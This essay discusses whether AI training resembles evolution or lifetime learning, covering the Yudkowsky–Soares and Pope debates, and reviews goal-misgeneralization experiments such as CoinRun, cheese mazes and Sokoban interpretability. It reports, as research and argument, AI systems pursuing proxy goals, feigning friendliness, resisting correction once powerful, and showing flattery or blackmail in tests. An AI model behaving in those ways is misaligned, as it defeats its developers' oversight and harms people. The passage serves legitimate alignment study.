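De Font-Reaulx's own proposal is that reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind estimates in order to decide what to do. A reward signal changes this estimate much as light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is. In both cases, the signal is only a means of judging something else. Other evidence can change the estimate too. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Pressing a button to produce reward signals would be like fooling one's own eyes, because it would distort the estimate without changing the value being estimated.

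Temporal-difference learning can still work on this account if the signals are right on average. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 but its sweetness produces a signal of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.45, then to 0.675, and on towards 0.9. Eating more doughnuts moves the estimate further from 0.2, so the person needs some other source of evidence, such as the label, to correct it.

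An obvious objection is that it is unclear what basic value is, and so what would make 0.2 the right answer. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates how strongly a person is motivated. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. We could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing were holy. But in that case, no signal could be better evidence of holiness than another. We would still need an independent way to tell a misleading signal from an accurate one, and to say what someone who still wants the doughnut has got wrong.

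The proposal is also hard to test against its rivals. A reader's comment on *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, an online essay with a similar thesis, describes a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't want to hurt them, and avoids it. He may be discounting his pleasure as misleading evidence, or he may have two conflicting values, one of which usually outweighs the other. Addicts often know that a drug acts directly on the brain, yet still crave it. De Font-Reaulx could compare this to an optical illusion that persists after we know about it, while Berridge would say that the drug has made them want it more without changing any estimate of its value.

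All three explanations also start with outcomes to which the mind can attach a reward or a value. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what people value lies in how they divide up those outcomes. She imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different meal, even if her reward for each dish were unchanged.

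## Whether machine training resembles evolution or lifetime learning

Evolution selected people for fitness, but hardly anyone tries to maximize it. People also don't simply pursue the reward signals that train their brains. Writers on AI draw different lessons from these two mismatches. Which mismatch is the better guide to AI depends on whether training a network is more like evolution or more like learning within a single lifetime.

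### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known version of the argument from evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured one thing throughout, the spread of genes.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as tasty food and friendship, and who pursue them even where they no longer help to spread genes.
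3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way. It keeps whatever inner machinery improves outward behaviour, and nobody chooses that machinery.
4. So training an AI for X gives little assurance that it will want X, especially once it has abilities and options that it lacked in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares add premises about power and conclude that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

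*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why selection tends to produce proxies. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would need concepts of winter, food and mating, and to understand how they are connected. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters before any of them had such a brain, and an urge to hide nuts was much more likely to arise by mutation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent likewise to produce whatever improves behaviour soonest, including crude drives that remain as the system becomes more capable.

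The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), summarizes the argument as the claim that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it, just as it would have been hard to predict that people would like ice cream. This is stronger than the claim that people don't want fitness. Someone who knew that our ancestors needed calories and could taste sugar and fat might have guessed that people would like something such as ice cream, while still being right that they wouldn't care about fitness.

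### Two ways to map biology onto training

The premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection relies on a particular mapping, which we can call training-as-evolution. Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, a person corresponds to the trained model, and what a person learns in life corresponds to what the model picks up from its input once its weights are fixed.

The alternative, training-as-learning, compares gradient descent to how experience changes one brain. The developers then correspond to evolution, because they choose the network's architecture and reward function much as evolution shaped the brain's layout and innate rewards.

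| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Gradient descent | Developers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Frequencies of genes in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights of one network | Architecture, data and reward function |
| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second | Once per batch of examples | Mostly between training runs |
| Signal | Which individuals reproduce | Reward signals and prediction errors | Slope of the loss for every weight | Test results and judgement |
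| Size of what changes | About 750 megabytes | Roughly 100 trillion synapses | Billions or trillions of weights | Code and settings, plus the chosen data |

The figure of 750 megabytes for the human genome comes from *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also in the book's supplement. Human DNA has 3 billion bases, and each stores 2 bits because it is one of four kinds. The total is 6 billion bits, much of it repetitive. If a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them. It can't specify the strength of each synapse, so it has to work through general rules for how the brain grows and learns.

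Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts every weight directly. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

Selection also takes in information slowly, at a handful of bits per generation by Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate. If one animal in four survives to breed, selection supplies about 2 bits on a simple count, because picking one out of four takes two yes-or-no answers. A gradient step, by contrast, uses a separate slope for each of billions of weights.

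Supporters of training-as-evolution can accept all this. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a handful of assumptions the two processes make the same kind of change, and that calculating the slope is just a vastly more efficient way to find it. A small example shows why. Suppose a population has equal numbers of birds with beaks of 9, 10 and 11 millimetres, which leave 0.9, 1 and 1.1 offspring on average, and that offspring inherit their parent's beak length exactly. The average length then rises from 10 to about 10.07. When average fitness is 1, as it is here, the rule is:

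change in average trait = variance of the trait × slope of fitness

Multiplying the variance, about 0.67, by the slope, 0.1 per millimetre, gives the same 0.07. The variance corresponds to the learning rate.

The equivalence between selection and gradient descent is about how a quantity changes, so we can't use it to decide which quantities to compare. Selection follows the slope of fitness with respect to genes, while gradient descent follows the slope of a loss with respect to weights. Weights are more like synapses than genes, because they are part of the machinery that produces behaviour from moment to moment.

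How much this matters depends on how people get their goals. Byrnes, answering the online question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), said that evolution was mostly designing a learning algorithm. He contrasted this with the view of Tooby and Cosmides, who give lifetime learning a smaller role, and said Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that view. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, selection shaped many human goals fairly directly, as the comparison of training to evolution assumes. If Byrnes is right, a long process of learning comes between selection and a person's goals, and no comparable process comes between gradient descent and the network it trains.

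### Pope's case for training-as-learning

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, argues that evolution affects a person's values only through that person's innate rewards, way of learning and surroundings. Once these are known, evolution gives no further information about the person's values, so he thinks an AI's training should be compared to one person's learning. Human learning also provides far more evidence, because there are billions of people with slightly different brains and upbringings, while the human species evolved only once. In predicting how an AI's values would relate to its training, Pope at first gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning and about 4 per cent to evolution. He has since moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

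Pope also thinks evolution could not have made people want inclusive fitness, because none of our ancestors had the concept. Selection works on differences between individuals, and if nobody could value fitness itself, there were no differences in how much people valued it. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* asked why evolution gave people any motive besides inclusive fitness, and noted how recently anybody had understood natural selection. In Pope's view, the missing concept explains why people don't pursue inclusive fitness, but doesn't imply that an AI will fail to value something it can easily represent. However, an AI's designers may want something harder to represent than a high rating from a user.

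Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that a person born today has learned from modern surroundings since birth and never lived among the hunter-gatherers of the distant past. Modern people are therefore not a trained system that has met new conditions. In terms of the red-door mazes, the experimenter has trained a new agent in mazes with blue doors, rather than moving the agent trained with red doors into one. It is no surprise if the two agents behave differently.

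This is a good objection to comparisons of whole ways of life, but a weaker one to comparisons of innate tastes. Each new brain still starts with the old liking for sweetness, so that taste now operates in new conditions, even though they are not new to the person.

Soares uses "sharp left turn", the phrase in Pope's title, to mean a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. He points to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. Pope attributes that growth to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. If human culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

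Developers have no such reserve to release. To copy evolution, they would have to train a network for billions of steps, discard it, make one small change to the design and start again. Instead, they spend most of their computing power on a few large runs, and the preliminary runs can be much smaller. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

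Pope compares gradient descent to a brain's learning, but he rejects inferences that put developers in evolution's place. Developers, he argues, choose a training method for reasons that have little in common with the causes that made some genes spread.

### Replies to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that treating people as new training runs would explain why they behave differently from their ancestors. This does not reassure him, because it would mean that a learner's values depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems.

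Mowshowitz also argues that the human case must be some evidence. If people had deliberately maximized their genetic fitness, we would surely have found that encouraging, so the fact that they didn't should worry us at least a little.

Pope answers that an observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the observation more likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that trained minds generally tend to want something other than what training selected for. If this mismatch was certain to appear in humans given that tendency, and had only a 10 per cent chance of appearing without it, the human case raises the probability of the tendency to 91 per cent. If the peculiarities of evolution made the human mismatch certain either way, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Pope made this argument mainly about the leap in human abilities, but he thinks the same holds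 for goals. His explanation makes the human mismatch less surprising, but giving the human case no weight would require being sure that a general tendency would have made no difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but think some of the differences make matters worse. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genes for real friendliness were a simple way to make them seem so, because a small genome can't hold a complete guide to deceiving people. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without real friendliness.

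In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the idea of raising an AI like a child. People can predict each other by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. They conclude that an AI given a child's upbringing would not develop the same values as the child.

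Pope accepts part of this. A reader asked him about a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society, and he answered that it would probably value very different things than a person does, because it would lack human reward circuitry. So if training resembles lifetime learning, an AI's values will depend on its own rewards and experiences, which developers can at least observe, but it won't necessarily learn human values from human surroundings.

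### Whether selection had a single target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, disputes the premise that selection always favoured the same thing. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until factory soot blackened the cities. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see and became common, until the air cleared and pale moths took over again. In Sotala's view, selection favoured one trait and then another, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each.

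He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths and lets more of them breed. In one generation, the gene for pale colour goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the gene for dark colour goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These fitness values measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but it would be odd to say she was breeding for fitness.

According to Sotala, evolution selected people to want many things, including sex, children and good stories, and people still want these things. They have small families because they weigh these desires against each other, as people did long before modern contraception. If so, human history is weak evidence that an AI trained to care about one thing would keep caring about it as it became more capable.

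One commenter replied that the breeder and the birds select moths differently. The breeder chose a colour first, and moths of that colour survived because she had chosen it. In the wild, the soot came first, and dark colour spread because it helped moths survive. What happened when the soot disappeared supports this reply. Selection turned against dark colour but still favoured whatever helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the target of selection better than any colour does.

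The commenter also pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on a fixed target, only on drives that used to have certain effects and now have others. A Go program that trains against copies of itself may benefit from a tactic only until its opponents learn to counter it, even though the program is still rewarded for winning.

Sotala accepts this weaker version but rejects the stronger claim that an AI's behaviour would by default depart so far from its training that it became unrecognizable. The commenter answered that drives as abstract as curiosity and the fear of death can lead to unprecedented actions, such as eradicating smallpox. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have had little trouble understanding why anyone would want to eradicate a disease or explore the moon. The two may therefore agree about the drives but disagree about how reassuring they are, since a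 familiar motive can lead a more capable agent to do something its makers never tested.

### Whether human numbers count as success

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) gives another argument against the premise about people. Measured by how many copies of its genes exist, the human species scores more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. If intelligence had instead led species to stop reproducing and die out, we might have found the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs, but Cannell knows of none. He thinks it doesn't matter whether individual people consciously pursue fitness, because evolution relied on several overlapping drives and the result was an enormous success.

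His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One of them describes a gene that helps its carriers while harming the whole species. For a numerical version, suppose that animals without the gene leave this many offspring each, where 1 would keep the population steady:

1.2 − 0.4 × share of the population with the gene

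Carriers of the gene always leave 0.1 more offspring on average than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. The population grows by about 20 per cent a generation when the gene is rare, but shrinks by 10 per cent a generation once everyone has it. Selection favours the gene throughout, although the outcome would be a failure by Cannell's measure.

Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups, which limits such genes, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. But population size is evidence of what people's behaviour achieved, not what they wanted, and Tooby and Cosmides credited population growth to food production and public health. Another critic of the argument from evolution objects in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* that wanting to pass on one's traits is the same as wanting to pass on one's genes. That may be true of some parents, but most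 parents have far fewer children than they could.

Cannell's comparison is also between two populations. A reader asked him to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell compared this to a medieval person who took over the world by magic, and put the chance that the resulting world would still do well in evolutionary terms at between 50 and 90 per cent. He considered the remaining risk of disaster high. He is more optimistic overall because he expects power to be spread over many AI systems, whose different failings would partly cancel out. Failings that the systems shared because of similar training would not cancel out.

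### What each mapping predicts

If training resembles evolution, a trained AI will want a mixture of things that went together with high scores in training. Some of these may seem strange to its designers, and a more capable AI will find new ways to get them, as people did by inventing sweeteners. Good behavior throughout training would therefore be little evidence of what an AI would do with more options.

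If training resembles lifetime learning more than evolution, an AI's goals should be more closely related to the experiences that training rewarded. Pope gives the example of a person who grew up loving dogs, and who would be very unlikely to wipe out dogs if he became extremely powerful. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, concludes that "You do get what you train for." Its example is a child raised in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral. We can predict with some confidence that the child will grow up to think so too.

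Both examples leave out that children also come to reject what their parents taught them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people differ widely in their values, which would alarm an engineer who needed the same result every time. It is also unclear what the child was trained for. If parents reward a child for saying that lending at interest is wrong, she may come to believe it, or she may only come to value their approval.

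People do not simply want their reward signals, either. Pope expects most people would refuse to press a button that would maximize their reward but kill a relative. He counts this as a mismatch between people's goals and their training. Such a mismatch is reassuring for designers who fear that an AI will seize control of its reward, but it is a problem for those who hope to determine an AI's goals by choosing the right reward function.

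The two analogies disagree most about how predictable the mismatch between rewards and goals is. An experimenter could train many networks on the same rewards from different random starting weights, then offer them new options. If training resembles lifetime learning, the networks should mostly choose options similar to whatever earned rewards in training, and changing the rewards should shift those choices in a foreseeable direction. If the networks instead developed many different goals that nobody could have guessed from the rewards, the result would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Agreement between the networks would not be enough to refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because all the networks might have learned the same proxy.

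### Features of AI training without a biological counterpart

Language models begin by learning to predict human writing. No animal starts life this way, and the stage fits neither the comparison to evolution nor the comparison to lifetime learning well. By the time developers start rewarding a model's answers, it can already represent honesty, kindness and much else that they might want it to value. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so Pope's explanation of why evolution failed to make them value it would not apply to language models.

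A model may represent a value without holding it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. In their view, a model trained on human text is like someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between aliens. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the troubling behaviour of current models, such as flattery or blackmail in tests, is recognizably human, as we would expect if the models had picked up human motives from human text. But a skilled predictor of human text might also behave this way without having any such motives.

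Developers can also edit the training objective. If a reward turns out to favour flattery, they can change it, add new examples, and continue from an earlier copy of the same network. They can test that copy in thousands of invented situations and compare the results. In natural selection, there was nobody to notice that people had started to prefer sweetness to nutrition, or to go back and try a different reward.

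*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder's work rather than to natural selection. A breeder has a result in mind, looks at each generation and decides which animals to keep. Paul Christiano thinks that if careful and friendly people bred humans for friendliness and intelligence, the process might work until the descendants were far more capable than anyone alive today. But breeders select on what they can see, so a breeder who keeps the dogs that never bite while she is watching may get either gentle dogs or dogs that bite only when she is away.

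Barnett and colleagues think repeated correction has already made language models much more responsive to their users' instructions, and expect developers to keep finding and fixing faults as the models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction works only while an AI is too weak to resist it, so the goals of a superintelligent AI would have to be right the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would give developers time to learn from their mistakes. Even then, developers can correct only the faults that show up in a system's behaviour, and a network that pursues a proxy for the training objective will show none until it meets a situation where the two require different behaviour.

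## What small trained networks do when objective and proxy separate

Researchers can deliberately separate an objective from its proxy in simple video games, because they write the reward function and can change one feature of the game at a time. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first systematic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels of each game, so that a network could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. During training, another feature of the game was correlated with the reward. They then stopped training and tested the networks on levels where that correlation no longer held.

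### Coins, cheese and keys

| Game | What earned reward | What went together with it | Change at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The coin was at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The cheese was in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the corner |
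| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Yellow colour and line shape | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Collecting keys, which were scarce | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach the coin. It kept these skills at test, so its failure to get the coin wasn't due to general incompetence. But an agent that runs to the right will collect many coins by accident, which makes its success rate hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained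 agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them weakly.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it at test. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins in the rest of it. The maze agent needed more variety. When the cheese was placed at varying points around the top right corner during training, the agent continued to rely on location until the region containing those points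 was quite large.

In the maze with the line, the reward gave the agent no reason to favour either shape or colour, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. The designer's intention is clearer in keys and chests, where only chests earned reward. With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key is worth one reward. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are worth nothing, but the agent fetched them anyway, which delayed the reward. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

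An agent trained in this way has two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a value estimate that predicts future reward and helps to train the policy. In CoinRun, the value estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate was higher next to the wall. So two parts of one agent can learn different proxies, and this policy didn't pursue the position where the agent's own value estimate was highest.

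### Following a demonstrator into penalties

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other researchers had built to learn from demonstrations. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each incorrect visit. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner, and to remember the order if the partner disappeared partway through.

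During testing, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It kept following although its inputs included its past rewards, from which it could in principle have detected the penalties.

The reward was correct throughout training, but it could not distinguish between two strategies. Suppose that a game has five visits, each worth 1 or −1:

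| Strategy | Partner knows the order | Partner always goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the partner | 5 | −5 |
| Follow until the first penalty, then explore | 5 | −1, plus whatever exploring earns |

Training included only games in which the two strategies earned the same reward, so reward-based updates did not favour the more cautious one. The penalties distinguished the strategies at test, but by then the agent's weights were no longer changing.

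This result limits what we can conclude from Gwern's example of a network that learns to switch levers. The agent that followed its partner also had a memory and received its past rewards, but it didn't learn to abandon a partner that led it to penalties. In Gwern's example, the rewarded lever changed during training, so it paid to respond to failures. A partner that always knows the order provides no such practice. The developers of the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn which ones to follow. (They had also trained it to predict where its partner was. This earned no reward for following, but may have made the partner more prominent in what the network learned.)

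An agent can also cause the change in conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple, −1 for colliding with a monster, and 0 for picking up a shield, which lets it destroy a monster. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields was sensible. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200 steps.

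Even continued learning may correct a mistake too late. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn without interruption in a small world where it earned 1 for each tree it chopped down. The chance of a new tree growing at each step was about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. As the agent became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the chance of regrowth with no trees standing was zero, the trees never came back. Shah and colleagues interpret the agent's goal as chopping as fast as possible, which had matched the reward while the agent was clumsy. The agent may instead have been trying to maximize its reward over time but not yet have learned how trees grow.

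### Training for the rare cases

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which following the proxy would lose reward. With ordinary training, they needed about 10 per cent of such levels in a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, and about the same in a game with keys and chests. About 1 per cent was enough in a game where the cheese is usually on a dish. The share needed therefore depends on the game, and the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun won't always be enough.

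They explain the failures by the fact that training maximizes an average. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels and is worth 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.01 per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead consider the policy's regret in each level:

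regret = best expected reward possible in the level − expected reward of the policy

Regret is the gap between the best reward an agent could get in a level and the reward it gets. When the cheese is away from its usual place, the mouse's regret is 1, however rare such levels are. A proposed alternative is to train the agent on levels that a second program chooses because the agent's regret there is high. If a policy's largest regret is within 0.01 of the smallest achievable, its average reward is provably within 0.01 of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the second program can always find the levels where the agent's regret is highest.

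Real programs can only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two that do. One keeps a collection of levels with high regret and reuses them, and the other also makes small edits to those levels. Both prevented the failure in the corner game when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner. When the editing program was given the best possible reward for each level, it worked in all three games, even when as few as 1 in 100,000 of the original levels separated the objective from the proxy. If none did, it could succeed only if its edits could create such levels.

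Estimating regret was difficult in keys and chests. The best possible reward was unknown, so the programs compared the agent's recent performance with its previous best in that level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the agent appears to have nothing left to learn from the level. In this game, the editing program that used estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

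The method also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. The researchers could easily ensure this because they had defined the reward as reaching the cheese. Outside such games, a designer's reward function is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, and training on those situations could then reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards from the new levels. Their program compared images from 50 test levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin. After further practice on the test levels with that reward function, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without human input, got it 65.42 per cent of the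 time. The method belongs to the researchers' own company and its details are proprietary, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test. But it illustrates how little extra information may be needed once someone has identified the competing goals.

Developers train current language models in several stages, which may reward different things. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to pursue an object of a certain colour and shape, then trains some of them to pursue a different one. The researchers measure which of two objects each agent chooses in an unfamiliar maze. If the first training object still affects the choices of agents later trained to pursue the second, the latest training objective is not enough to predict an agent's goal.

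### Inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 block of squares in the top right corner. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where at some point it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner.

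The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so its goal was not simply the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. A planner that used only the number of steps would ignore straight-line distance, which can be short even when the walk is long, as when the cheese is just behind a wall.

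This fits Pope and Turner's account, in which different contexts activate different tendencies. Turner supervised the study. But a network with a single goal might produce a similar pattern if it detected distant cheese poorly.

The network turns each image of the maze into many grids of numbers, called channels. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze, leaving the image and the other channels unchanged. The network's preferred move at the choice point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

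The researchers could also redirect the network by raising one number, out of 32,768 at that stage, to 5.5. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked best for places near the path to the top right corner. In small mazes without cheese, the network's average probability of taking each correct step towards the chosen place was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11. At those rates, it would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

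In another test, Mini and colleagues calculated how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. When they did a similar calculation for the corner, adding the difference drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

The network clearly encodes where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves. Whether the network also encodes reaching the cheese as an outcome is less clear. When the substituted numbers placed the cheese far from the corner, the network ignored that location, just as it often ignored real cheese there. The channels therefore seem to mark where the cheese is, whether or not the network is heading for it. A simple rule, such as "turn towards a high value if it is close enough", could use the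 same channels.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make it unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. Its designers did not give it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

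Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity at each square. One predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths grew from both ends, and in some games the network dropped a blocked route and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, its later behaviour matched the predicted paths increasingly closely over the extra rounds of computation.

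To test whether the network used these paths, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of about the same size.

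| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely from set to set, but the difference is large in most rows. The agent also still solved the puzzle after the researchers diverted it, as one would expect if it chose routes because of where they led.

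Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that ordinary training could produce a network that searches for good actions, and Bush and colleagues' result is some of the best evidence that it can. The result doesn't show what objective the search serves, because they altered the network's planned route but not its destination, and the reward never conflicted with a proxy in their levels. To show that the network represents boxes on targets as its goal, a researcher would have to change the target locations it encodes and find that it pushes the boxes to the new locations.

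### A wrong goal, a habit or an unnoticed change

An agent that runs past a coin may be trying to reach the end of the level, may have a habit of moving right, or may fail to register that the coin has moved. Making the coin invisible can't show which explanation is correct, because an agent that never detects coins and one that detects them but is indifferent to them would both behave as if the coin weren't there.

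Looking inside the network is more informative than observing its behaviour alone. The maze network internally represented the cheese's position even when it went to the corner instead, so it had not simply failed to detect the cheese. A behavioural test might be enough for the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. If it reliably chose a yellow line over a yellow gem, it must be able to detect shape and have given colour more weight in the first choice. Shah and colleagues suggest another test, giving the agent a little more training on the intended task. If it learns much faster than an untrained network would, it already had most of the necessary abilities.

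Researchers test whether a rat's lever pressing is a habit by making the food repulsive and seeing whether the rat still presses. This is hard to copy with a network that has stopped learning, but an experimenter can change the route to the goal instead. In CoinRun, moving right is both the response that training rewarded and the way to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, which looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a destination. A level whose end could be reached only by first going left would be a better test. The mazes already provide a similar test, because the way to the top right corner often involves moving left or down, and a fixed habit of moving up and right would get stuck.

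Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to calculate the probability that an agent has a goal from its movements. They compare how likely the movements would be for an agent heading to some particular square with how likely they would be for a device that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The calculated probability of a goal was 0.9999 for movements that led reliably to the reward's old location and 0.07 for movements that were random except along one memorized path.

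However, the researchers constructed these movements themselves on a 20 by 20 grid, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. The device could also see only one square, and a habit that responded to the whole screen would be much harder to distinguish from a goal.

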